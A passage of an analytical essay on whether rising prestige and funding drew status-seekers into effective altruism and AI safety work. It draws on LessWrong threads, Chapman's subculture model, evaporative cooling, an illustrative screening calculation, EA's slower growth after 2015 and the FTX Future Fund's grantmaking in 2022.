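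The example is good, but it concerns attention on LessWrong, where readers knew the subject and could tell a new idea from a confident restatement of an old one. Attention from television producers would have encouraged different work. The commenter who worried about a swarm had already agreed that rewards like attention on LessWrong were good, so the two disagreed less about status than about who should give it.

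In a further reply, a contributor argued that people have achieved a great deal by working together for outside rewards, without selflessly agreeing on every detail. Few people who build bridges or make medicines would do it for nothing. Their employers face a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone with different interests to do what you want, but they manage it well enough for bridges to get built. The contributor saw no reason why the problem should be harder in alignment. In their experience, alignment work was unusually easy to check in detail, compared with the work of a builder or a company's programmer.

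That last claim is the weakest part of the reply. Some alignment research consists of proofs, which a reader can check, but it is much harder to check whether a theorem will matter for an AI system that nobody has built yet. A funder might wait fifteen years to find out, and none of the papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent check. If outside rewards work best where buyers can inspect the product, then alignment research was poorly suited to them in 2018.

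Someone else pointed to AI research itself, which had become one of the most prestigious academic fields during the 2010s and had probably attracted many people who wanted money and status. Startups sold on hype had multiplied, yet progress had, if anything, sped up. The commenter suggested that a sudden rise in prestige produces a lot of nonsense and even fraud, but that most of it stays outside serious research circles, while the best people benefit from the extra money and visibility.

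This is probably the best evidence in the thread against the argument, because it concerns a field close to AI safety that went through a much larger boom. Progress in AI has not slowed in the years since. But AI researchers are protected by public tests that alignment researchers mostly lack. Anyone can check whether a new image classifier makes fewer mistakes than the old one, so a team that produces only fashionable talk soon falls behind. The same commenter understood that the years of the AI boom had been some of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's most successful, both in money and in output. The institute's leaders later concluded that its alignment research had failed to keep pace with AI, so an organisation can do well from a boom without the problem getting closer to a solution.

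The institute was already willing to hire people from outside. Matthew Graves, who handled much of its recruiting, wrote in the thread that it wanted engineers and that they didn't need extensive familiarity with alignment research. An engineer could lack that familiarity and still be committed to the institute's goals. But a manager can check an engineer's code, and nobody can check a new hire's opinion about which research direction to pursue in the same way, so an organisation could hire for skill in some roles and be stricter about motives in others.

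By the end the two sides were fairly close. The commenter who warned about prestige said it might not be harmful on balance and was only something to be aware of. Another participant strongly favoured incentives but thought they had to be designed carefully, so that people didn't learn only to score well on whatever the community measured.

### Chapman's model of subcultures

The best-known general account of how popularity ruins a group is *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015) by the writer David Chapman, who had subcultures like music scenes in mind. In Chapman's account, a few creators first invent something new, such as a musical genre, a religious sect or a political theory. They attract fanatics, who create little but give time, money and organisation. Chapman calls both groups "geeks" because they are fascinated by details that bore everybody else.

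If outsiders can enjoy the new thing without mastering the details, "MOPs" (members of the public) arrive. They come to have a good time and contribute as little as they reasonably can. Geeks welcome them at first, because a crowd is flattering and its ticket money lets some creators quit their day jobs. But the fanatics end up organising events for people who would rather talk about sport. MOPs also prefer whatever is least strange about the new thing, so some creators make simpler, friendlier work for them. Effective altruists call this loss of distinctive ideas and standards "dilution".

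By now the group has prestige, a network of relationships and a paying audience, but the geeks have little idea how to exploit them. "Sociopaths", a word Chapman uses informally and not as a diagnosis, do know how. They befriend the creators, and dress and talk like them, but more smoothly. The geeks may be suspicious, but the MOPs can't tell the difference and outnumber everyone else. The sociopaths raise prices, hire some of the fanatics and take most of the credit. After a couple of years the new thing is no longer new or interesting, and the sociopaths move on.

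Chapman thinks the best ratio is about six MOPs to each geek, because the MOPs then bring more energy than they use up. Above about ten to one, the fanatics burn out. He gives no data for these numbers, so they are best treated as an experienced observer's guess. He recommends making a subculture hard to join, which he says successful ones always do. He expects that keeping out MOPs will keep out sociopaths too, because sociopaths come only when there is a crowd to exploit. But he also thinks geeks need sociopaths if the new thing is to become more than a hobby, and he suggests that geeks learn some of the sociopaths' tricks.

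Much of this fits effective altruism, which had its own inventors in Oxford and California and its own volunteers who ran student groups. But a music scene gets its money from the crowd, while effective altruism got much of its money from a handful of very rich donors. A person who wanted some of that money only had to impress a few grantmakers and didn't have to wait for a crowd to gather. Keeping out casual members would therefore protect this movement less than Chapman's model suggests. However, a few grantmakers who know the subject may be harder to fool than a large crowd.

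In *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls Chapman's essay a classic but says he has not seen many of the takeovers by sociopaths that it describes. In the groups he has watched, good people begin by cooperating, gradually cooperate less and then turn on one another, each believing that they alone represent the true spirit of the movement. If he is right, a movement can decay after a boom even if it admits no bad people, and better screening would not prevent this.

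### Evaporative cooling

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) had described nearly the reverse of Chapman's process eight years earlier. Its analogy comes from a method physicists use to cool a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the atoms left behind are colder on average, even though none of them had to slow down.

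Something similar can happen to a group after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The most sceptical members, who had restrained the rest, are the most likely to leave. Suppose ten people hold a belief with strengths from 1 to 10, averaging 5.5. If the three most moderate leave, the average rises to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer objections and may become more extreme through talking to one another.

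*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* uses the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand as an example. When they learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, a substantial fraction followed Branden towards a looser version of her philosophy, and those who stayed were mostly her strongest believers. Departures can also shift a group's views without a scandal. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted every libertarian until most of them left, and the list moved well to the left. He concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once the oddest member leaves, someone else becomes the oddest.

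His evidence for the wider pattern has since weakened. He began by claiming that cults often come back stronger after a major shock, and drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. The book reports that the group recruited harder after the flood failed to come. According to Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, newly unsealed papers show that the group had been recruiting well before the date, that its leader later recanted, and that it soon dissolved. Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find the effect. One found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic.

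LessWrong readers noticed the problem for Yudkowsky's essay. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* (2025), a discussion of the new paper, one reader who had not seen the archives thought Kelly was probably exaggerating the gap between the book and reality. Even if Kelly is right about everything, a group's average conviction still rises when its less convinced members leave, provided the group survives and those who stay keep their beliefs. The Baha'i group lost conviction as well as members, which is the opposite of evaporative cooling. People also tend to overestimate how often groups survive a shock, because surviving groups are easier to study than those that have disappeared.

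### Opposite predictions

Chapman's model and evaporative cooling predict opposite changes in a group's membership, but they are easy to confuse because in both the group gets worse when its membership changes.

| | Chapman's model | Evaporative cooling |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Popularity | A shock or a quarrel |
| Who leaves | The most devoted members, exhausted or disgusted | The most moderate members |
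| What happens to the ideas | They become milder and more conventional | They become more extreme |
| Suggested remedy | Make it costly to join | Tolerate dissent, and be slow to expel people |

A movement's critics can use the two models to explain anything that happens. They can say that newcomers have diluted the movement if its members become more moderate, or that the moderates have left if they become more extreme. Someone who wants to learn anything from the models has to say in advance which one applies, and the trigger helps with that choice. A movement in the middle of a boom should follow Chapman's pattern, and one that has just had a scandal should follow Yudkowsky's.

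The remedies also conflict. High barriers protect standards during a boom, but they keep out the moderately interested people whose doubts would be useful in a crisis. Yudkowsky saw some of this tension. In the same essay, he defended excluding trolls from online discussions, and even kind but uninformed people from technical mailing lists, arguing that specialists can't get much done if they have to keep explaining the basics.

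Both processes could also happen at once. If some early members leave because the conferences have become too corporate, and some moderates leave because everyone talks about extinction, the average opinion on a survey could stay the same. Asking who left and why is more informative. If Gleiberman is right that people who cared about poverty drifted away as AI became the dominant concern, that would be a case of cooling during a period of growth, without any scandal.

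### A worked example of screening

Popularity can change a movement's membership even if its recruiters remain just as good at screening applicants. In a simplified example with invented numbers, every applicant is either committed or seeking status, and an organisation accepts 80% of the committed applicants and 20% of the status-seekers.

Suppose that in a quiet year, 100 committed people and 10 status-seekers apply to an organisation, which admits 80 of the committed and 2 of the status-seekers. About 98% of its 82 entrants are then committed, and its staff may well conclude that they are very good at judging character.

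The movement then becomes popular. Committed applicants rise by half, to 150, and status-seekers rise fortyfold, to 400. With the same screening, the organisation admits 120 committed people and 80 status-seekers.

| | Quiet year | Popular year |
|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants | 100 | 150 |
| Status-seeking applicants | 10 | 400 |
| Committed entrants | 80 | 120 |
| Status-seeking entrants | 2 | 80 |
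| Status-seekers among entrants | 2.4% | 40% |

The screening multiplies the ratio of committed people to status-seekers by four, which is 80% divided by 20%. This raises the ratio from 10 to 40 in the quiet year, and from 0.375 to 1.5 in the popular year. Most of the quiet year's good result came from who applied rather than from the screening.

To get back to the old ratio of forty to one, the organisation could admit only 3 status-seekers alongside its 120 committed entrants. It would have to cut its acceptance rate for the 400 status-seekers who applied from 20% to 0.75% without turning away any more committed applicants, and no interview is accurate enough to do that. A stricter and more realistic test might accept 40% of committed applicants and 5% of status-seekers. The organisation would then admit 60 committed people and 20 status-seekers, which would cut the status-seekers' share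 to 25% but leave it with fewer committed entrants than before the boom.

Yet the popular year also brought in 40 more committed people. Whether the organisation gained overall depends on what the 80 status-seekers do. If each of them contributes even a little, it gained. If they do harm, it still gained unless the average status-seeker destroys more than about half as much as a committed member adds, because there are 78 extra status-seekers and 40 extra committed members. This assumes that the committed members work as well as before. If the status-seekers contribute nothing and distract them, the gain disappears once the committed members become a third less productive.

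The number of committed people matters most when members work separately and good results are easy to recognise. Donations are the clearest case. Someone who gives $4,000 for bednets to impress people saves about as many lives as someone who gives out of compassion, so the charity has no reason to care how many of its donors are vain. Mathematics is similar, up to a point. If ten people publish useless papers and one publishes a breakthrough, other researchers can ignore the useless papers as long as they can recognise them.

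The share of committed members matters more when members make decisions together. Committees, peer review, hiring and elections all depend on who is in the majority. Trust also depends on the share. A researcher can mention a half-finished idea or a doubt about a funder to almost anyone at a conference where 98% of the people are committed, but this would be unwise if 40% were looking for an advantage. The share also affects a movement's reputation, because outsiders usually judge it by whichever members they happen to meet.

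The share also matters when places are scarce. Suppose the organisation still has only 82 places in the popular year and fills them at random from the 200 people who pass. About 49 places will go to committed people and 33 to status-seekers. That is 31 fewer committed people than the 80 it admitted before the movement became more popular.

Mentors were scarce in AI safety in 2018. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, Critch says he couldn't hand over complicated assignments because so few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations. Raemon added in the comments that newcomers needed several long conversations before they were of any use, and that those who couldn't work independently became an obligation for their mentors rather than allies. Each mentoring place that went to the wrong person was therefore unavailable to someone better suited to the work.

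Under the fourth premise, the problem grows over time. Suppose the popular year's entrants screen the next year's applicants, and the status-seekers among them cannot tell the two kinds of applicant apart, so they accept half of each. Since they are 40% of the screeners, the organisation now accepts 68% of committed applicants and 32% of status-seekers. From the same pool of 150 and 400, it admits 102 committed people and 128 status-seekers, who are now the majority. An organisation can avoid this by leaving admissions to people who joined before the boom, but then a small group of old members chooses everybody else.

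### Mixed and changing motives

Most people who work on a cause want it to succeed and also want a promotion, so real applicants don't divide into two kinds. The definition of a status motive allows for people who want both. Chapman likewise calls his own categories ambiguous and changing, and adds that anyone may move from one role to another.

The contributor who began alignment work for attention shows how a motive can change, or at least stop mattering. People who join for company or a career spend their days with colleagues who take the aims seriously, and many will come to share them. If 30% of the 80 status-seekers in the popular year became committed, the organisation would have 144 committed members and 56 status-seekers, whose share would drop from 40% to 28%. Newcomers are more likely to become committed when there are few enough of them for existing members to talk to, so the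 speed of growth may matter more than the final size.

Motives can also change in the other direction, when committed people come to need the community's esteem after joining. One commenter on Raemon's post described a group of depressed rationalists in Berkeley who were trying to help with AI risk. Because their friends approved of this work, they were likely to build it into their self-image, and then every failure hurt their self-esteem as well as their productivity. The commenter recommended studying AI away from others who were doing so and keeping a separate circle of friends. Screening could not have caught this problem, because none of these people had joined to get rich and their need for esteem developed later.

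Committed people sometimes have to seek attention too. A software developer in the American Bible Belt wrote in the thread that nobody nearby would take AI risk seriously and nobody in the online community knew they existed. The developer worried that getting noticed would be a status game that took time away from learning. Their efforts to meet the right people would have looked much like a careerist's to a grantmaker.

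Sceptics have a more basic objection, which is that "status" can explain anything. People who never mention status can be said to care about it as much as people who talk about it, on the grounds that they are hiding their interest. Someone who works on AI safety can be accused of wanting esteem if they take a low salary and comfort if they take a high one. Because a theory that fits every possible case predicts nothing, the argument about popularity is only worth having if it makes predictions that could turn out false.

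### Evidence that would confirm the argument

A rise in applications after a rise in pay proves little, because many committed people couldn't afford to apply before. A drop in pay or prestige is a better test, because people who came for those rewards should leave sooner than others. If members who joined during a boom leave at the same rate as members of the same age and seniority who joined before it, the boom probably didn't bring in many status-seekers. If they leave much faster, and go to better-paid jobs unrelated to the cause, the second premise looks right.

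Even this comparison can mislead, because newcomers leave most organisations faster than long-standing members do, and people who joined the movement before its boom have already had years in which to quit. A fair test would compare people at the same point after joining, for example the share of each year's entrants still involved three years later. A scandal makes it harder to tell why people left, because it both lowers the movement's prestige and offends its members' consciences, giving careerists and idealists reasons to leave.

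Funders could test the third premise with records they already have. They could check whether the scores interviewers or grantmakers gave people for commitment predicted what those people did later, especially when the helpful choice was the less impressive one, such as publishing a negative result, closing a failing project, or recommending that a grant go to a rival. If the scores predicted these choices well, the organisation's screening would be much better than the argument supposes.

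The fourth premise is the most important and the hardest to test. A funder could remove the names and dates from grant applications made before and after a boom, ask experienced reviewers to rate how much each project would help with the original problem, and compare the ratings with its own decisions. If the projects funded after the boom were rated lower than those funded before it, and the difference was greatest where newcomers had made the decisions, the standards had probably shifted. Some reviewers would need to come from outside the movement, since early members might prefer the kind of work they started with.

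## Slow growth by choice, 2015 to 2020

From about 2015, the leading effective altruist organisations stopped trying to reach as many people as they could. In *What caused EA movement growth to slow down*, a member who joined in 2011 guesses that the movement started with 100 to 200 people in 2009 and roughly doubled every year until 2015 or 2016. At that rate it would have had at least 100,000 members by 2019, but the member thought it had 20,000 at most, judging by a Facebook group of 16,482.

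Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalled that in 2014 and 2015 leaders discussed the dangers of growth, and that in 2015 the view that growth might be a bad idea gained ground. He was commenting on *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?*, a 2021 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies. A large movement is harder to steer, he wrote, and its members may refuse to change direction when new evidence calls for it. The movement was also turning towards existential risk, where it needed rare skills more than a larger membership.

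### Ideas that lose accuracy as they spread

The Centre for Effective Altruism called its main argument for caution the "fidelity model", where fidelity means how accurate an idea stays as people pass it on. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) begins with the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line until it is garbled. Effective altruism's problem is slightly different, because the audience hears the words correctly but a short article has no room for most of the reasoning behind them.

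Earning to give was the movement's own example of an idea that lost detail as it spread. The full argument depends on who would otherwise take the well-paid job, what skills the job teaches, and whether a cause is short of money or of people. MacAskill took fifteen pages to set it out in a philosophy journal. When he and others gave newspapers a simpler version, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

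Vaughan judges a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can convey, how much detail it allows, whether the audience is open to changing its mind, and whether the speaker can correct misunderstandings. A long conversation does well on all four criteria, and a political row on Twitter on none. The Centre therefore moved its effort from the mass media towards books, podcasts, academic work, conferences and local groups.

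Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, had already explained why a bad impression could do more harm than it seemed to. His model places people according to how much they know about a movement and how favourably they feel towards it. In one example, a movement of 10,000 people gains ten members a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people at once, which puts growth a month ahead of schedule, but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. The month's head start adds about 80,000 person-years of work. The lost 1% is 10,000 people, who would have contributed 200,000 person-years in the first two decades after the movement reached full size.

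The fidelity model has a gap. Suppose a newspaper article reaches a million readers and 1% of them understand it properly, while a conference reaches 1,000 people and 80% do. The article produces 10,000 people who understand the idea, and the conference produces 800. This result depends heavily on the 1%, which is an invented number. Whether the article was a mistake also depends on what the other 990,000 readers do. Someone who wrongly believes that effective altruism is only about giving to GiveWell's charities may still pay for some bednets. A politician who half understands the risks of AI could write a bad law, which was one of Karnofsky's worries in 2016, so the case for fidelity is much stronger for AI than for malaria.

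### First impressions and irreversible steps

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, complained that many people still thought his organisation was mainly about earning to give, although its staff had said many times that this was not usually the best option. He wanted to avoid making a similarly misleading first impression in China. The first Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. Todd recommended finding a few people who knew both the culture and the ideas well, and waiting until there were about a hundred members before writing anything for them.

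Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel made the general argument in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017). A small movement can grow later, but a large one can hardly shrink without serious damage, so staying small keeps both options open as long as nobody knows which size is better. Waiting is only worthwhile if people will learn something useful in the meantime, and Schubert and Garfinkel accept that keeping options open matters little if the best opportunities to do good will soon be gone.

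They also point out that a movement with some minimum chance of taking an irreversible step each year will almost certainly take it eventually. Each new set of leaders has to choose restraint again. If the chance of taking the step is 5% a year, for example, the total chance is 64% over twenty years and 92% over fifty.

### Early members and exceptional ones

Early members can shape a group long after they have stopped running it. Effective altruists call this "founder effects", a term borrowed from biology. One reply in *Is founder effects EA jargon* explains that a group keeps some of the peculiarities of the unusual people who started it, even accidental ones such as liking Harry Potter. Will Payne, in advice to community builders, describes how this happens through events, which attract people who resemble the organisers and put off people who don't, until everyone left wants the same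 kind of event. This is a good reason to choose early members carefully and to worry about recruiting through friends, who tend to resemble the founders too.

The Centre for Effective Altruism was less comfortable with another of its arguments, that a few people matter far more than the rest. The Centre's *A three-factor model of community building* estimates the good a person does by multiplying their resources, the share they devote to helping, and how much good each unit of that share does. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives 10% to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for every $1,000 provides five such years annually. The Centre thought each factor varied at least tenfold among members, so some people could be expected to do a thousand times as much good as others.

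That gap exists only between people near the top on all three factors and people near the bottom on all three. If the factors are unrelated and a tenth of members are near the top of each, one member in a thousand is near the top of all three, or about five people in a movement of 5,000. Using the model also requires somebody to judge whose work does the most good. The Centre thought that the long-term future was probably most of what matters, and it was more optimistic about people who roughly agreed. It recognised that using agreement as the only test would encourage groupthink.

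The Centre for Effective Altruism set up a team to work with promising individuals. It also used an engagement funnel, a model of how many people are at each stage from first curiosity to a career or donations. The Centre's *Models of Community Building* concludes that its staff should concentrate on the later stages, where people are already highly engaged.

### Dilution and three other ways to fail

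Rebecca Baron's *Movement Collapse Scenarios* (2019) asks readers to imagine that by 2024 effective altruism has disappeared or stopped doing anything useful, and offers four explanations. In one, which she calls dilution, newcomers flood the movement without understanding its core ideas, and misapply or politicise them. Discussion gets worse, and people come to use "effective" as loosely as advertisers use "healthy". The original members can't carry on quietly, because everyone they talk to will mistake their ideas for the popular version.

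Sequestration is closer to the opposite. Leaders pay attention only to prominent or promising members, and the others feel unwanted and leave. The leaders then lose both their supply of recruits and the people most likely to tell them they are wrong. A movement collapses through attrition when members leave one at a time, because they burn out, start families or change their minds, and recruits don't replace them fast enough. Distraction can happen while the movement is still lively. Members go to events and enjoy the debates but no longer check whether their work helps anyone. They might spend months investigating whether a hypothetical technology could work without asking whether it would matter if it did.

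Slow growth mainly protects a movement against dilution. It makes attrition more dangerous, since there are fewer recruits to replace people who leave, and concentrating on exceptional people makes sequestration more likely. Baron's one major recommendation was to beware of ideological isolation, and she thought the community was already something of an echo chamber.

She also doubted that dilution would always be bad. If much of society became slightly better at choosing charities, the benefit could far outweigh the damage to the original movement. She thought this was plausible for global poverty and animal welfare, but very unlikely for existential risk, where success may depend on the quality of a few people's ideas. Leaders who had come to care most about AI therefore had more reason to fear popularity than those focused on malaria.

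### Whether growth had really stopped

Applied Divinity Studies thought that effective altruism had stagnated. The money GiveWell directed to charities jumped in 2015 and then roughly levelled off. Open Philanthropy's grants and Google searches for "effective altruism" both peaked in 2017, and the searches then fell back to about their 2015 level. This was odd, because Open Philanthropy had been paying for community building since 2015 or 2016. Applied Divinity Studies suggested that a taste for effective altruism may be close to innate, and that by 2015 nearly everyone who had it had already heard of the movement.

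Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Why does Applied Divinity Studies think EA hasn't grown* that the two charts about money largely tracked the same money. Tuna and Moskovitz funded nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grants and supplied a large part of GiveWell's total, and one couple's spending is weak evidence of a community's size. Membership of Giving What We Can had grown about sevenfold since 2015. Google searches measure current curiosity, and someone who joined years ago has little reason to look the movement up again.

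Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities had compiled about thirty measures of growth in 2018, and Grace counted only two that had peaked by 2015. In a follow-up, *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, Applied Divinity Studies sorted some of Hurford's measures by whether they had grown between 2015 and 2018.

| | Rose | Flat or falling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Page views at 80,000 Hours | Google searches; views of the Wikipedia article; visits to GiveWell and The Life You Can Save |
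| Joining in | Sign-ups to the 80,000 Hours newsletter; activity on the movement's Reddit forum | Survey respondents who called themselves effective altruists |
| Giving | Donations that survey respondents reported | Donations to GiveWell's charities from people other than Open Philanthropy, until a later rise |

Most of the flat measures in the table concern people meeting the ideas for the first time. That fits a movement whose leaders had stopped advertising and were trying to get more from existing members, but it also fits one that was using up the recruits of earlier years. The survey figures can't show which explanation is right. Hurford and Savoie noted that participants fell from 2,532 in 2015 to 1,837 in 2017, but the number recovered the following year, and it depends heavily on who promotes the survey.

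Some people suited to effective altruism had probably not heard of it yet. Hurford disputed the claim that they all had, replying that more than 95% of American university students had not heard of it and that many people in the EA Survey said others had convinced them. Max Avar later pointed out that GiveWell raised $595 million in 2021, up from $293 million the year before, so donations had not reached their limit when they levelled off earlier. But persuading people was slow, even in person. Floris Wolswijk, who ran a local group, told Applied Divinity Studies that its members had spoken to more than 800 people over the years with only marginal results, including at least one person who pledged a tenth of their income.

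Applied Divinity Studies came to accept that the slowdown was mostly "according to plan", and there is good evidence of a plan. The movement's newsletter had grown dramatically through Facebook advertising, but its editors stopped running the ads. They surveyed subscribers and found that almost all of those who had gone on to donate or change career had found the newsletter through earlier involvement in the movement. Good Ventures was also holding money back until GiveWell and Open Philanthropy could find enough good uses for it.

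But restraint doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The Life You Can Save, the charity founded by the philosopher Peter Singer, wanted a broad audience for effective giving, and its web traffic was flat too. Its director, Charlie Bresler, said in Devex's *Can this movement get more donors to maximize their impact* that he worried the movement "cannot scale". The slowdown also began by 2016, before Vaughan published the fidelity model. Leaders may have chosen slow growth partly because it was getting harder to grow quickly.

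### Disagreement among insiders

In February 2020, 80,000 Hours published anonymous answers about whether the movement should grow faster or slower. It had interviewed people whose work it respected, so the answers show the range of opinion among insiders but not how common each opinion was.

One interviewee wanted effective altruism to stay narrow, because very large movements are hard to manage and effective altruists were still working out what their movement was. The interviewee suggested aiming at people who were both in roughly the most altruistic tenth of the population and in the top 1% of performers in their fields. If those two qualities are unrelated, one person in a thousand has both. That is about eight million people worldwide, which is still hundreds of times more than the movement had at the time.

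At the other extreme, someone thought the target should be "100% of everybody" and said that almost no philanthropists they met outside the movement had heard of it. Another thought it was a mistake for EA Global, the main conference, to be smaller than it had been four years earlier, since the community would need more than a few thousand talented people to achieve its goals. In between, one person was very happy about the switch to careful growth but wondered whether it had gone slightly too far, and another worried that growth had slowed almost to the point where members would get bored.

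The most interesting answer was that the movement's right size depended on when powerful AI would arrive. If it was only a few years away, this person argued, leaders would be too busy to build a mass movement, and most of their public outreach would be deceptive because it would not mention that they expected the world to change completely within ten years. If powerful AI was further off, the movement would die out unless it recruited and trained younger people. Nobody knew which was true, so the leaders remained ambivalent. Short timelines also weaken Schubert and Garfinkel's reason for staying small, since there is little point in preserving the option to grow later if the crisis comes first.

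Several interviewees cared more about how members treated one another than about the community's size. One wanted a community that would be delighted by a schoolteacher who gave a tenth of their income to a malaria charity. Instead, people could feel "basically worth nothing" unless they worked for one of a few organisations focused on AI arriving soon.

### What restraint cost

The Centre for Effective Altruism had foreseen that feeling. It insisted that people with more resources don't matter more as people, but admitted that members might find it hard to separate the value of someone's work from the value of the person. It also expected to overlook some promising people. A reader of Baron's essay gave a reason to expect many such errors, citing research in which work-sample tests had a correlation of only about 0.3 with later job performance, which accounts for about 9% of the variation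 between people. If a test of the actual job predicts so little, an organiser who talks to a student at a conference is unlikely to do much better.

The proportion of men among EA Survey respondents hardly changed between 2017 and 2020, though the White share fell. Slow growth didn't create the gender imbalance, but a movement that takes in few newcomers, many of them through personal contacts, has fewer chances to correct it.

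The people who lost most were probably those who did what the movement asked and then couldn't find a place in it. 80,000 Hours had taught them to see their careers as their main chance to do good. By then Good Ventures was giving away about as much each year as Giving What We Can had recorded in its whole history, which made an ordinary member's donations seem less important and a job in the movement more so. Scott Alexander observed that these jobs had become much harder to get. Later members had to learn an established field and break into an existing social network, whereas early members had helped build something new. One of the 80,000 Hours interviewees called the difficulty of finding work "a sore point" and feared that growth would make it worse.

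Student groups added to the number of people seeking jobs in the movement. One organiser told Applied Divinity Studies that the group at Brown University had put more than 100 people through its introductory programme within two years of starting. A few dozen groups like that could produce far more keen graduates than the movement's small organisations could hire. Leaders had cut back on publicity but kept recruiting at the universities whose students were most likely to want those jobs.

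Nobody kept a good count of the people who were disappointed. Agarwalla and Khandelwal criticised the funnel model for encouraging organisers to measure the people who stay and overlook members who are frustrated or have left. An organisation that tracks only its most engaged members can easily conclude that its strategy is working.

### Focus and who chose it

When members changed cause, they most often came to favour the long-term future, a much stranger concern than global poverty. This does not fit dilution as Vaughan described it, which would have made members' ideas more conventional.

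The EA Forum's guide *Value of movement growth* warns that rapid growth could bring in many people with particular interests who slowly reorient the whole movement. Effective altruism shifted from poverty towards AI without growing quickly or becoming popular, with its leaders ahead of its members. Slow growth probably helped the shift, since it gave the leaders a small community of people who would read long arguments. For anyone worried about AI this was a success, though a member who had joined for the bednets could fairly say that the movement had lost its focus.

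The period is also a poor test of whether popularity attracts people who want status. The organisations limited publicity, but grants and salaried jobs, which would attract careerists, were becoming more plentiful. Competition for the jobs was fierce, so employers could be selective, and most applicants had joined when the movement was small and rather odd. A large increase in funding could quickly change both the level of competition and the mix of applicants.

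## The FTX money of 2021 and 2022

Effective altruism received a large increase in funding in 2021, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had followed the movement's old advice about earning to give. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present* (2022), he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX expressly to build a fortune and give 99% of it away. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Before the bankruptcy, members of the movement spent months arguing about how so much money would change it.

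### The fortune and the Future Fund

MacAskill's *EA and the current funding situation* (May 2022) put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and his FTX colleague Gary Wang's at $5.9 billion. Together they had about twice the $14 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had two years earlier. Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of his wealth, and Wang most of his.

MacAskill recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in the poorly lit basement of an estate agent's office, on starting salaries of £15,000, and ate baguettes with hummus every day. The Centre could pay them at first only because he had lent it £7,000, his life savings. He now calculated that the movement's donors could spend about $2 billion a year without touching their capital, roughly twice what he expected the movement to distribute in 2022.

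FTX Foundation openly wanted to start an effective altruist community in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, and some of the new money went on bringing people there. In October 2021 its *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) offered people already working on effective altruist projects their travel, up to six months' housing, a shared office and $10,000.

Its main grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had written his thesis on the far future, led a team of five that included MacAskill, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, through three routes (Future Fund, 2022).

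| Route | Grants | Total | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors, who chose projects themselves | 168 | $31 million | 110 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 6 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 3 |

The regrantors were part-time grantmakers outside the fund. The Future Fund began with 21 of them and had more than 100 by April. Each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

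This arrangement let people use what they knew about projects that a central office would never hear of. It also gave a persuasive applicant many chances. If each of 100 regrantors had a 1% chance of believing a false story, an applicant who approached them all would have a 63% chance of fooling at least one. The fund kept its list of regrantors private, which made it harder to approach many of them. One reader thought privacy would also spare regrantors from wondering whether every new acquaintance wanted money, and recalled a former grantmaker who had left partly because of the flattery.

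The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Two people read each application, and most of the successful ones also went to two or more experts. Beckstead had heard that people imagined a much more careless process. Writing for the Future Fund in May, he listed the steps before a typical grant: a recommendation, a check for legal, public relations and other risks, expert advice where relevant, a second staff member's endorsement and an independent final review. These steps could catch a harmful project, but none specifically tested an applicant's motives.

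### Students, organisers and a bestseller

Payments to young people caused the most argument. On 3 April 2022 the Atlas Fellowship (2022) announced a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme for about 100 talented high school students. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund each gave the programme $5 million. Its founders thought clever teenagers wasted their free time on things like rowing to impress Harvard, and wanted to free them to work on something that mattered. But the $50,000 also gave students a reason to try to impress Atlas, and those who had learned to impress Harvard could use the same skills.

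University groups also had far more to spend. Members described weekly restaurant dinners, all-expenses-paid weekend retreats, flights to conferences and wages for student organisers. Many people assumed that FTX was paying. Beckstead replied that the Future Fund had started only recently, had done little community building, and was not the main funder of most of what people were complaining about. In its June figures, the fund nonetheless listed $34 million, about a quarter of its total, under "Effective Altruism" and $20 million under artificial intelligence. The figures don't show how much of the $34 million reached student groups.

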